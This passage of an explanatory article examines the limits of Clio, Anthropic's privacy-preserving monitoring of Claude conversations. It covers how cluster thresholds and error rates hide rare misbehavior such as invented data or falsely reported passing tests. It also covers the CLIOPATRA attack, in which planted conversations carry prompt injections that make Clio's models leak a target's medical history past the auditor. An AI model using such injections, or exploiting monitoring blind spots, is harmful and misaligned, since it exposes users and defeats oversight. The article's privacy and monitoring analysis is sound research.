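Empty categories are also hard to interpret. In ATLAS, 29% of the detailed occupations, including fast food cooks and police patrol officers, had no task that reached the minimum of 25 users. Iscenko and colleagues point out that an occupation can be missing because its workers don't use AI, or because too few of them do to meet the privacy rules.

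## Minimum cluster sizes and rare misbehavior

Clio's aggregation threshold sets separate minimums for the number of conversations and the number of accounts in a cluster. Clio discards any cluster below either minimum before an analyst can see it.

The minimum number of accounts does the most to protect privacy. If one person discusses a divorce with Claude in 200 conversations, a cluster of those conversations could meet a minimum based only on conversation count, and its title would describe one person's life. The same rule can hide a fault in the model. Suppose Claude invents measurements in 200 conversations with a researcher who uses it to keep a lab notebook. The failure is serious and persistent, but Clio would discard a cluster about it because all the conversations come from one account.

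Tamkin and colleagues don't give a value for either minimum. Researchers outside Anthropic have used 50 as an example. Google's minimum in ATLAS is 10 users per cluster, and OpenAI's minimum is 100.

### How common a behavior has to be

Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations, every conversation comes from a different account, and Clio analyzes a random sample of a million. A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 conversations should appear about 10 times. The actual number will vary from sample to sample, and for rare, independent events the *Poisson distribution* describes how much:

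*P(exactly j cases) = e^(−λ) × λ^j ÷ j!*

Here λ is the expected number of cases, e is about 2.718, and j! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to j. The chance of at least 50 cases is 1 minus the sum of the probabilities of 0 through 49 cases. When λ is 10, this chance is less than one in a billion billion. When λ is 50, as it is for a behavior that occurs once in 20,000 conversations, the chance is 52%.

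Those are the chances if every case lands in the same cluster. The last column below shows them if the cases divide evenly between two.

| The behavior occurs once in | Expected cases in a million | Chance of a cluster with 50 cases, if all land together | Chance if they split between two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 conversations | 10 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 20,000 | 50 | 52% | 0.001% |
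| 16,000 | 62.5 | 95% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | Over 99.99% | 77% |

A split between two clusters is still a mild assumption. The 5,000 cases of flattery in the earlier example were spread over 2,000 clusters.

The minimum cluster size also affects how rare a behavior an analysis can detect. With a minimum of 100, a behavior would have to occur about once in 10,000 conversations to have an even chance of filling a cluster, while with a minimum of 10, once in 100,000 would be enough. Readers therefore need to know both the minimum and the sample size to judge what an analysis could have missed.

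### Dropped clusters and absorbed cases

A rare behavior can disappear from Clio's results in two ways, and lowering the threshold helps with only one of them.

If ten people ask about an obscure model of insulin pump and the assistant invents the dosing instructions each time, the topic is unusual enough that these conversations might form their own cluster. Clio would then drop the cluster for being too small. With a lower threshold, the analyst would see a cluster about the pump, but its title might not mention that the instructions were false.

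If an assistant falsely tells ten programmers that their tests pass, the conversations join large clusters about debugging, just as the cases of flattery join large clusters about other ordinary requests. These clusters easily meet the minimum size, so lowering it, even to one, wouldn't reveal the false reports.

The insulin pump conversations could also end up in a large cluster. K-means is designed to minimize the total squared distance, J, and ten conversations contribute little to it. Suppose they lie at a squared distance of 1 from the center of a large cluster about diabetes. Giving them their own center would reduce J by about 10. Using that center to split another cluster of 500 conversations would reduce J by 25 if it lowered their average squared distance by 0.05, so J would be lower with the ten left in the diabetes cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can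 group rare, outlying topics poorly.

An analyst could ask for more clusters, which would make it easier for a small topic to get its own. But dividing a million conversations into 20,000 clusters would leave an average of 50 in each. With a minimum of 50, Clio would then discard a large share of ordinary clusters.

Developers could show how much the dropped clusters leave out by publishing the percentage of conversations in them. A figure of 2% would mean that up to 20,000 conversations in a sample of a million were missing from the results. Developers can't publish a similar figure for absorbed cases, because Clio doesn't record them as unusual.

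### Counting without clusters

A directed question can measure much smaller rates because the cases don't need to resemble one another. Ten cases in a million count as ten whether they concern insulin pumps, Python or wedding speeches. The result is also a single number for the whole sample, which normally reveals far less about any individual than a written description of ten conversations would.

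Anthropic published some very small rates shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, which the company carried out with Anthropic Insights. The percentages are Anthropic's, and the last column converts them into conversations:

| Kind of conversation | Share | Number in 250,000 |
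|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 |
| Elections or voting specifically | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| Requests that violate Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% | 5 |

The 0.002% in the last row is a share of all 250,000 conversations, or about five conversations. Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026) reports that the 250,000 were a random sample of US conversations from September 21 to 27. The percentage is too small to be a share of only the political or election conversations, because 0.002% of the 14,375 political conversations is about 0.3 of a conversation, and 0.002% of the 1,275 election conversations is about 0.03.

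The 0.002% figure represents about five conversations. If all five were about elections, they made up 0.4% of election conversations, or one in 255. The 0.002% figure measures how much of Claude's traffic breaks the election rules, but the 0.4% figure is more useful for judging how often people who bring up elections try to abuse the model.

The sample may have contained even fewer than five violating requests. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reports that the 0.01% for voting recommendations was the upper end of Anthropic's 95% confidence interval, which would put the number of voting recommendations in the sample nearer 15 than 25. If Anthropic also used the upper end for violating requests, the sample probably contained one.

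With a count of five, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one in 154,000 conversations to one in 21,000. The behavior is rare even at the upper end, but chance alone leaves a sevenfold range of plausible rates.

Five or 25 conversations are too few to fill a cluster of 50, so Anthropic probably obtained these figures by having a model classify each conversation. The figures measure misuse, meaning how often users made forbidden requests. Establishing whether Claude complied would require a separate question.

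A rate from one week in September also may not apply to November. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. If the same 0.4% of those election conversations had broken the rules, violating requests would have risen to about one in 5,000 US conversations, even with no change in how election users behaved. Anthropic says misuse remained rare, but that rate could also be described as rare.

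Small counts make it hard to tell whether a new model is worse than the old one. Suppose a perfectly accurate count finds 10 cases of some serious misbehavior in a million conversations with the old model, and the new model misbehaves this way twice as often. A million conversations with the new model should then contain about 20 cases. But the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 5.5, so chance could plausibly produce a gap of 10, and the developer would have no clear evidence that the new model is worse.

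### When the count is zero

Finding no cases doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If a behavior occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce an empty sample 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound, and for large samples it is close to a simple fraction:

*95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Zero cases in 250,000 conversations would be consistent with any rate up to about one in 83,000, and zero in a million with any rate up to one in 333,000. At that last rate, a service with 100 million conversations a month could still have 300 cases a month.

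The formula assumes that the model detects every case. Dividing the bound by the model's *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it detects, corrects for missed cases. If the model detects half of all cases, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ n. If it detects one in ten, as might happen with a subtle deception, the bound is 30 ÷ n. If it never detects a behavior, a count of zero provides no bound.

The absence of a cluster is much weaker evidence than a count of zero. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the sample could have contained up to 49 cases. The upper bound on the rate is then about 62 ÷ n, or one in 16,000 for a sample of a million, because at that rate the chance of reaching the threshold is 95% in the table. This bound is about 20 times weaker than the bound from a count of zero, even if all the cases would have landed in one cluster. If they would have scattered across topics, the analyst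 can infer almost nothing from the missing cluster.

### When most of the flags are false

A more common problem with directed questions is that the count isn't zero, but most of it is wrong. Suppose an assistant deceives the user in one conversation out of 10,000. The model answering the question has a sensitivity of 90% and a *false positive rate* of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one innocent conversation in a thousand. Those would be very good error rates for a judgment about deception. In a million conversations:

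- 100 contain deception, and the model flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 do not, and the model flags about 1,000 of them.

The total is about 1,090 flags, of which 92% are false. Reporting the flag rate as the rate of deception would overstate the true rate by a factor of 11.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. A standard remedy is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which subtracts the expected false positives and then allows for the missed cases:

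*estimated rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)*

The flag rate here is 0.10899%. Subtracting 0.1% leaves 0.00899%, and dividing by 0.899 gives 0.01%, or one in 10,000, which is correct.

This works because the example supplies the exact error rates. In practice, the analyst has to estimate them, and the correction subtracts two numbers that are nearly equal, so a tiny error in either has a large effect on the difference. With the same 1,090 flags:

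| False positive rate the analyst assumes | Estimated rate of deception |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | One in 1,500 |
| 0.1% (correct) | One in 10,000 |
| 0.11% | Less than zero |

An error of one hundredth of a percentage point is enough to make the estimate negative, which is impossible for a real rate. Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, which readers could easily mistake for evidence that the misbehavior doesn't occur.

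Errors in the sensitivity distort the estimate less. If the model caught only 45% of the deceptive conversations but the analyst assumed 90%, the estimate would be about one in 20,000, half the true rate.

Estimating a false positive rate of about 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would require confirming that roughly 380,000 conversations were innocent and counting how many the model flagged. Anthropic's 2025 check of its question about pushback used 100 conversations. Even if the model flagged none of 100 innocent conversations, the false positive rate could still be as high as 3% under the 3 ÷ n rule, which is 30 times the rate in this example.

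The error rates can also change between the validation set and the real sample. A model might wrongly flag fiction in which the assistant plays a liar as deception. If such fiction is twice as common in the real sample as in the validation set, the correction will subtract too few false positives and count the rest as deception.

A very low flag rate limits how many false positives there can be. In Anthropic's election analysis, a false positive rate of 0.1% would have produced 250 wrong flags among 250,000 conversations, but the company reported a rate equivalent to about five flags. So either its method had a much lower false positive rate, or a further check removed most of the false alarms. All five could still be mistakes, and their small number is not evidence that the method caught most of the real violations.

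Asking a second model to review the flags would help if it made different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates but its errors were independent, it would keep 81 of the 90 true flags and only one of the 1,000 false ones. But models often make the same errors. If the second model repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 would remain, and 86% of the remaining flags would be false.

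People could estimate what share of the flags are correct by reading a random sample of the flagged conversations. If 16 out of 200 were deceptive, that share would be about 8%, and the analyst wouldn't need a separate estimate of the false positive rate. The research version of Clio is designed so that nobody has to read the conversations, but safety investigations, which run without the thresholds, allow a few authorized staff to read them.

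### Larger and screened samples

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is the wrong tool for finding rare behavior, even when the consequences could be serious, as with one isolated case of extreme misuse. They describe this limitation as inherent in Clio's design, unlike the errors that better models and prompts might reduce. They also say that Clio can't conclusively prove that a behavior is absent.

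One response is to analyze more conversations. If a misbehavior occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, a sample of five million would have an even chance of containing at least 50 cases, and a sample of 6.2 million would have a 95% chance. The larger sample would cost about $4,700 at the corrected 2024 estimate of $76 per 100,000 conversations, which is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size.

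A larger sample works for a behavior tied to one distinctive topic, such as the insulin pump. It doesn't help much with the false test results, because honest conversations about code increase in the same proportion and the false results remain a tiny share of every cluster they join. For a directed question, more data reduces the random variation in the count, but with the error rates above, 92% of the flags would still be false.

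If a behavior occurs three times a year across the whole service, even a sample of every conversation from that year won't contain 50 cases. Pooling several years would mix different models, and the fault might occur in only one of them.

The other response is to screen the sample first, as Anthropic did in 2024 for its runs on computer use and the US elections.

Screening makes rare cases a larger share of the sample, but it can't increase their number. Suppose a million conversations contain ten cases of some misbehavior, all in discussions of politics. If politics accounts for 5.75% of conversations, a perfect screener for politics would keep 57,500, and the rate would rise from one in 100,000 to one in 5,750. But there would still be only ten cases, too few to form a cluster of 50.

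The benefit is greater for a directed question. With 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate, the model would produce nine true flags and about 1,000 false ones in the full million conversations, so 99% of the flags would be false. In the screened sample, it would produce the same nine true flags but only 57 false ones, so 86% would be false. This improvement depends on someone guessing correctly that the behavior occurs in political conversations. If half the cases were in conversations about health, the screener would discard them.

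The results from 2024 don't show that screening overcomes the minimum cluster size. Both runs were safety investigations, so Clio didn't apply a minimum. And most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as producing campaign material, which is fairly easy to recognize and probably one of the less rare violations.

Screening by behavior, which means clustering only the flagged conversations, is more promising than screening by topic. The false alarms among the 1,090 conversations that the model flagged for deception might well form their own clusters, perhaps one about fiction and another about honest mistakes. The analyst could then reword the question to exclude them. If the 90 true cases were alike, they could form a cluster large enough to pass a threshold of 50. If deception occurred only once in 100,000 conversations, the flags would include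 only nine true cases, and Clio would either drop them or merge them with the false alarms.

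## Privacy tested by experiment, and an attack on it

Minimum cluster sizes are meant to protect users, but they also hide rare misbehavior. Judging whether that tradeoff is worthwhile requires knowing how well they and the other privacy layers work. Tamkin and colleagues claim that Clio's output does not "contain or reveal any private user information". They rely on measurements rather than a mathematical guarantee, because such guarantees are hard to apply to free-form descriptions.

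### Anthropic's measurements

The privacy auditor scores text on a five-point scale:

| Score | Whom the text could identify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An individual or very small group | A named man wants to resolve an argument with his named girlfriend |
| 2 | A specific organization or community | A jingle for a startup called Golden Gate Widgets and Gadgets |
| 3 | A few thousand people | An email inviting the writer's family to visit Springfield, Ohio |
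| 4 | Someone, but only with a lot of extra context | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
| 5 | Nobody | An analogy to explain lists and sets in Python |

Clio keeps clusters that score 3 or higher. Higher scores mean that a reader would find it harder to identify someone, regardless of the subject. For example, the auditor's prompt gives a 5 to a discussion about a user's severe suicidal thoughts because nothing in it indicates who the user is.

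Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and on the summaries and cluster descriptions Clio produced from them. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the conversation summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

That last result rests on far fewer than 5,000 cases, because each description covers many conversations. With 100 conversations per cluster, the figure in the paper's cost estimate, there would be only 50 descriptions. Finding no leaks among 50 is consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 6%. (The paper's list of runs gives the sample as 25,000 conversations, which would lower the bound to about 1%.)

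The researchers also tested the auditor on 1,237 descriptions. They took 607 from real clusters and made the other 630 by inserting fictional private information, such as names, addresses and financial details, into harmless descriptions. The auditor classified 98% correctly, making about 25 errors.

This shows that the auditor can find the kinds of private information its designers had in mind. But the auditor also produced the 10%, 1.5% and zero figures, so those figures wouldn't include any kind of leak the auditor doesn't recognize.

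### Why ordinary conversations are a weak test

The users in Anthropic's sample were presumably not trying to make Clio leak private information. When 50 strangers ask similar questions, the description of their cluster reflects what they have in common and tends to omit any one person's details. But an attacker who writes 49 of the 50 conversations can control what they have in common, and the cluster still meets a minimum size of 50 even though it contains only one real user.

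An attacker can also write text that the models inside Clio will treat as instructions, a technique called *prompt injection*. Three of Clio's four privacy layers depend on language models, so one text might defeat several of them. If each of the four layers missed one leak in ten, one leak in 10,000 would get past all of them if their failures were independent, but one in ten would if they always failed together. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that correlated failures could let private information through.

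An average leak rate can also understate the risk to someone whose conversation is unusual. Annamalai and colleagues argue that privacy has to hold for every person in the data, including outliers, and an attacker can choose to target an outlier.

### Planting secrets and looking for them

Researchers can test for privacy leaks by planting recognizable strings, known as *canaries*, in the data and checking whether they appear in the output. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) did this with 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics. The software inserted canaries, such as made-up email addresses and phone numbers, with a probability of 60%. It then sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and described each cluster by quoting examples from it.

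Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 (96.2%) had descriptions that repeated at least one. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted instances (2.8%) leaked. The rates differ because a quotation exposes only one or two people in a cluster. An individual user's risk is closer to 2.8%, but a company that published these descriptions would expose someone in nearly every cluster.

Mehta then combined two defenses, a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and software that deletes anything formatted like an email address, phone number, ZIP code or canary. No canaries leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

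Mehta didn't test the defenses separately, but the deletion software probably prevented most of the leaks. All 32 remaining clusters contained canaries. Only two of the original 52 clusters hadn't leaked, so at least 30 of the 32 would presumably have leaked without the deletions. Because the software had been given the canaries' format, the absence of leaks mainly shows that a program can remove strings in a known format.

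Clio's models write descriptions in their own words, so the 96.2% figure does not estimate how often Clio leaks. CanaryBench also counts only exact copies, and Mehta acknowledges that pattern matching misses descriptive identifiers, such as a developer from a particular town who posted about a startup on a particular day.

### How the CLIOPATRA attack works

In March 2026, two months after CanaryBench, Annamalai and colleagues released an attack that gets Clio's models to carry over details they should leave out. The paper, since accepted at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, calls the attack CLIOPATRA. In outline, it has four steps:

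1. The attacker knows a few facts about someone who has discussed an illness with an AI assistant, such as the person's age, gender and one symptom.
2. The attacker starts conversations that resemble that person's, so that Clio is likely to put them in the same cluster. There is one fewer than the minimum cluster size, so Clio will drop the cluster unless another conversation joins it.
3. The planted conversations include prompt injections that tell Clio's models to mention the medical history.
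4. The attacker searches the resulting cluster descriptions for the known facts and reads off the illness.

The second step turns the aggregation threshold to the attacker's advantage. If the cluster appears at all, the target's conversation is probably in it.

Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on a local copy of Clio, built from its published prompts, rather than on Anthropic's live system. They gave the copy 1,000 conversations from WildChat. They then added an artificial patient and ran the attack, repeating this for 100 patients. The patients' details came from a synthetic database covering 47 diseases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the patients' conversations, each of which mentioned the patient's age, gender, symptoms and medical history. The minimum cluster size was 50.

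The researchers first checked how much the conversation summaries revealed without any attack. When Claude 3 Haiku wrote them, 49% mentioned the disease, 53% the gender, 27% symptoms and 22% the age. These figures measure something different from Anthropic's much lower 1.5%. A summary about a middle-aged woman with diabetes names nobody, so it would probably score 4 or 5 on Anthropic's scale.

### How often it succeeded

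The main experiments left out the privacy auditor, which the researchers tested separately. These results are for an attacker who knows one symptom, with 1,000 WildChat conversations in the data:

| Models running Clio | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Guesses from the known facts, without seeing any cluster descriptions | 22% correct |
| Claude | Searches the descriptions and guesses if nothing matches | 34% correct |
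| Claude | Has a language model read the descriptions, and guesses if they don't help | 39% correct |
| Claude | Searches the descriptions and abstains if nothing matches | Answers for 17%, all correct |
| Qwen | Searches the descriptions and abstains if nothing matches | Answers for 65%, 98.4% correct |

The 39% is the attack's best result against Claude models, but it overstates how many of the 100 patients Clio exposed, because some of the correct answers were guesses. The search method, for example, was right about 34 patients when it could guess and 17 when it had to abstain instead of guessing, so half of its correct answers were guesses.

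The paper's abstract reports that the attack extracted medical histories in up to 65% of cases with nearly 100% precision. That appears to be the result in the last row for Qwen, a family of open-weight models that Anthropic did not design Clio's prompts for. The comparable figure for Claude is 17%.

An attacker who can abstain is more worrying than one who is right 39% of the time, because the answers they do give are reliable. With Claude, Gemma and Llama models, the abstaining attacker answered for 56 patients in total and was right every time, which suggests a true precision of at least about 95%.

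The attack became much less effective as the dataset grew. In these runs, the attacker knew five symptoms, and Clio used Claude models:

| Conversations in the data | Attacker abstains | Patients exposed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74% | 26 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 8 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 2 |

The planted conversations were less likely to end up in the same cluster as the target's when the data contained more conversations. Anthropic's studies usually cover at least 250,000 conversations, so the rate in them would probably be below 2%. An experiment with 100 patients can't measure rates much lower than that.

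Annamalai and colleagues also tried disguising the attack, so that a cluster's description looked like an unrelated request but still contained the disease. With Claude models, the share of descriptions that mentioned the patient's age, gender or symptoms fell from 100% to about 15%. The attacker abstained for 75% of patients, compared with 74% without the disguise, so the disguise barely weakened the attack. A person checking the descriptions for medical details about an individual could easily miss a disguised one.

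### Why the auditor found nothing

Across the four model families, the abstaining attacker extracted the correct disease from 163 clusters when it knew five symptoms and the data included 1,000 WildChat conversations. In the undisguised version of the attack, the privacy auditor read the descriptions of these clusters, flagged none of them, and gave more than half of them a 5. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor for all four families didn't help.

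The auditor explained its scores by noting that the descriptions contained no names or places, that many people share an age and gender, and that the symptoms were generic. These reasons make the scores defensible on the auditor's scale, which measures what a description reveals to a stranger. But the attacker already knows whom to look for and needs to learn only that person's disease. A better model following the same instructions would probably make the same mistake.

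Anthropic could object that an age, a gender and a disease aren't identifying information as Clio's prompts define it. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Clio paper makes a much broader privacy claim. They also ran a test with information that clearly wasn't generic. In 100 artificial conversations, a user asked for an app that displayed a company's name and used a secret API key. The key, a password for a software service, was 24 random characters long and practically impossible to guess. An attacker who knew the company and the type of app recovered it in 56% of cases.

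This second test is less damaging to Clio than it looks. The user in each conversation had asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which probably made it more likely to survive in the summary. The main pipeline in these experiments also had no auditor, and the auditor is instructed to reject descriptions that contain details like a company's name and an API key. The medical test is stronger evidence against Clio because the auditor did see those descriptions and passed them.

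Annamalai and colleagues believe that the systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have similar weaknesses, but they haven't tested those systems. OpenAI uses fixed categories, so there is no free-form description that could expose a disease or a key. An attacker could still use extra accounts to help a group reach OpenAI's minimum of 100 users.

Peter Kairouz of Google, one of the paper's three authors, also worked on Urania, a similar system with a mathematical privacy guarantee. The attack was less precise against Urania.

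### Anthropic's reply and the outside audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic. By their account, the company questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk. It was considering better filters for sensitive content in summaries and cluster descriptions, and limits on who could use Clio. The researchers doubt these measures would be enough, because filters miss things and attackers can disguise what they plant.

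Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) then announced the public release of Clio's cluster descriptions from a pilot with outside researchers, along with an additional privacy audit. Anthropic had given the descriptions to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users, with $1,000 in Claude credits and the offer of more.

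The auditors worked from a *threat model*, a document that defines which harms count and what an attacker can do. The harms include linking a named person to a conversation, learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, and exposing a small group or an organization's secrets. The attacker is a competent outsider who has the published data, public records and the best available AI models. Anthropic based this attacker on the "motivated intruder" in guidance from the UK's data protection regulator.

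The Imperial team did not re-identify anyone and found no violation of the threat model. It did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the project's text. Anthropic didn't count this as a violation, since it exposed no person, small group or organization. But the phrases had passed through Clio's models without an attacker's help, and the company plans to change how it generates descriptions so that they copy less text.

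The threat model, which Anthropic updated after giving it to the auditors, also considers an attacker who plants conversations. Anthropic judges this attack possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. The attacker wouldn't know a study's question or dates in advance, because Anthropic publishes the sampling window only afterwards. The planted conversations would have to survive random sampling, form a cluster above the minimum size, and get past automated and human review.

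Annamalai and colleagues reply that neither the audit nor the threat model rules out their attack. Outside researchers and their acquaintances may know how a study works before it runs, and an attacker can read the published results. They think Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to plant enough conversations, possibly millions. They cite one of Anthropic's misuse reports as evidence that malicious actors already operate at that scale.

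### How much each side has shown

The Imperial audit is good evidence that an outsider can't easily identify people from the clusters Anthropic released. It couldn't have tested CLIOPATRA, because that attack adds conversations before the analysis runs, and the auditors received finished results. So no experiment yet supports Anthropic's case against planted conversations.

Part of that argument is weaker for insiders than for strangers. Anthropic's threat model covers planted conversations and malicious researchers separately, but a malicious researcher could also plant conversations. The pilot partnerships began in February 2026, and the conversations came from April and May. A dishonest partner could have known the study's questions while the sampling window was still open, even without knowing the window's exact dates.

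Random sampling is a much better defense, and CLIOPATRA's main experiments don't include it. Suppose Anthropic samples one conversation in 200. An attacker might be able to start the 9,800 conversations needed to get about 49 into the sample, spread over enough accounts to meet Clio's separate account minimum. But the target's own conversation would also have only a one-in-200 chance of selection, however many the attacker planted. Multiplying that by the 2% success rate at 100,000 conversations gives about a one-in-10,000 chance of exposing a chosen person. The chance would be higher for someone who discusses the illness with Claude every day.

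An attacker who doesn't know the sampling rate or the minimum cluster size could plant more conversations to be safe. The researchers planted 1,000 in a dataset of 100,000. With Claude models, the planted conversations joined the target's cluster in 9% of cases. But the model that writes the cluster's description reads only 50 of its summaries, so the target's would be among them about 5% of the time. The attack would then succeed for fewer than one patient in 200, even before allowing for sampling.

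A higher minimum cluster size helps for the same reason. With a minimum of 500, the attacker would need ten times as many planted conversations, and the model would read the target's summary only one time in ten. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies, though the reason it gives is that the auditors identified an open-source project.

The local copy differs from Anthropic's current practice in two other ways that could matter. Anthropic now merges clusters that are too small instead of always dropping them, so a cluster that is one conversation short might be published anyway, and seeing it would no longer indicate that the target is in it. The local copy used Claude 3 Haiku, a model from early 2024, to write the summaries. Newer models may be better at ignoring planted instructions, but this needs testing, especially against attackers who adapt to them.

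CLIOPATRA disproves the strong version of Anthropic's claim, that Clio's layers together keep all private information out of its output. It does not show that an outsider could expose a chosen person in one of Anthropic's large studies, and the arithmetic suggests this would rarely work. Anthropic could learn more by letting outside specialists plant conversations about fictional patients in a live run, with the real sampling, minimums and human review, and then search the results for information about those patients.

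### Harm to groups

A cluster can also harm people without identifying any of them. Tamkin and colleagues call this a violation of *group privacy*, in which aggregated data reveals something sensitive about a community but nothing specific to any one member.

Suppose 5,000 speakers of a regional language ask Claude about working without a permit, and a study reports that this topic is unusually common in that language. The cluster would exceed any plausible minimum size, and the auditor would probably approve its description. An employer who read the study might still become suspicious of every job applicant who speaks the language. A larger cluster would make this worse because the finding would look more reliable. Clio doesn't support analysis by geography, partly to prevent misuse, but for some communities language reveals much the same information.

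Anthropic's threat model covers part of this problem. It includes disclosures about small, recognizable groups, such as a local religious congregation, as privacy harms, and it considers how sensitive the subject is. Narrowing a cluster to 20 real people is less serious if the cluster is about swimming than if it is about ending a romantic relationship.

The threat model excludes patterns in large populations from its privacy harms, because finding them is the purpose of the research. Anthropic leaves group privacy to the people who design and approve each study. They would have to recognize the danger in the question about language and work permits before running the analysis, because none of Clio's automated layers checks for that danger.

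## Differential privacy and its cost to detection

A cluster can meet a minimum of 50 conversations even if one attacker wrote 49 of them, and CLIOPATRA exploits this. Differential privacy is a stronger protection that limits what an output can reveal about any one conversation, whoever wrote the others. The limit covers everything in the conversation, including evidence that the model deceived the user.

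### Two definitions of privacy

A table of records is *k-anonymous* if each person's identifying attributes match those of at least k − 1 other people in it. Suppose a hospital publishes the age band, postcode and diagnosis of each patient, with k set to 50. A neighbor who knows a patient's age and postcode will find at least 50 matching rows and can't tell which is the patient's. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that Clio's aggregation threshold works on a similar principle.

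K-anonymity fails if all 50 matching patients have the same diagnosis, because the neighbor then learns it anyway. It also fails if the neighbor planted 49 of the rows.

*Differential privacy* is a property of the procedure that produces an output, and the procedure has to involve some randomness. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if this holds for every such pair and every set of possible outputs E:

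*Pr[M(x) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) is in E] + δ*

- **Pr[M(x) is in E]** is the chance that running the procedure on x gives an output of a certain kind, such as a report that mentions kidney disease.
- **Pr[M(x′) is in E]** is the same chance for the other dataset. Either dataset can be x, so the inequality limits both increases and decreases.
- **ε** (epsilon) is the *privacy budget*. One conversation can multiply the chance of any output by at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1. A smaller ε means more privacy.
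- **δ** (delta) is a small extra allowance, such as one in 100,000, for rare cases in which the factor e^ε isn't enough.

The inequality has to hold whatever the rest of the data contains, so planting 49 conversations doesn't weaken it.

Tamkin and colleagues found k-anonymity and differential privacy hard to apply to Clio's descriptions. K-anonymity requires a list of the attributes that could identify someone, but in free text almost anything could, including a dog's name or an unusual job. Differential privacy requires a limit on how much one conversation can change the output. This limit is easy to state for a count, because one conversation changes it by at most 1, and random noise can hide the change. But a model that reads 50 summaries might copy a whole phrase from one, and there is no obvious way to add noise to a sentence.

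### How Urania avoids the problem

Urania, a system from Google researchers, adds noise to numbers and then has a model write descriptions based only on the result:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation in up to 20 words, and software turns the summary into an embedding.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the cluster centers, with enough randomness to mask the effect of any one conversation. Urania assigns each conversation to its nearest center but keeps the assignments secret.
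3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold.
4. A model reads summaries of a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most frequent ones.
5. Another model writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords, without access to the conversations or their summaries.

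The last step uses none of the privacy budget, because nothing computed from a differentially private output can reveal more than the output itself. A prompt injection could distort the keywords chosen for its own conversation, but it would not reach the model that writes the description.

The keyword list also needs protection, since a user's surname on it would be a leak. The list can be built from public data, or from words in the private conversations whose noisy count exceeds a threshold. If ε is 1, δ is one in 100,000 and each conversation supplies up to five words, the formula in Liu and colleagues' paper sets the threshold at 55. A word would have to appear in roughly 55 conversations to have an even chance of making the list, so a rare topic could be as hard to see as it is in Clio with a minimum of 50.

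Noise can also make an empty cluster appear to contain conversations. If the cluster's noisy count happens to pass the size threshold, Urania gives it random keywords, and the model writes a plausible description of conversations that don't exist.

### What the noise costs

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio that had no formal privacy guarantee, using conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They measured how many of the baseline's topics Urania also found. They also had a language model choose which system's summary better described a given conversation. The total ε in this table includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list, which the paper fixes separately:

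| Total ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Baseline topics found | Judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% | Not reported |
| 17 | 24 million | 72% | 62% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | 3,000 | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 150 | 8% | 64% |

None of these settings combines good coverage with a strong guarantee. At an ε of 17, Urania found most of the topics, but a single conversation could make an output up to 24 million times more likely, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. At an ε of 5, Urania missed 92% of the topics, and a single conversation could still raise the chance of an output from 0.1% to 15%.

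Much of the loss came from the private clustering. With a smaller privacy budget, the algorithm found fewer usable centers and put some of them far from any conversation, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The loss may also have been uneven. Lowering ε from 17 to 14 removed 11% of the summaries but 36% of the topic coverage, which led Liu and colleagues to suspect that the algorithm systematically excludes certain types of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. This matters more for safety work than the average loss does, because unusual conversations are probably among the first excluded.

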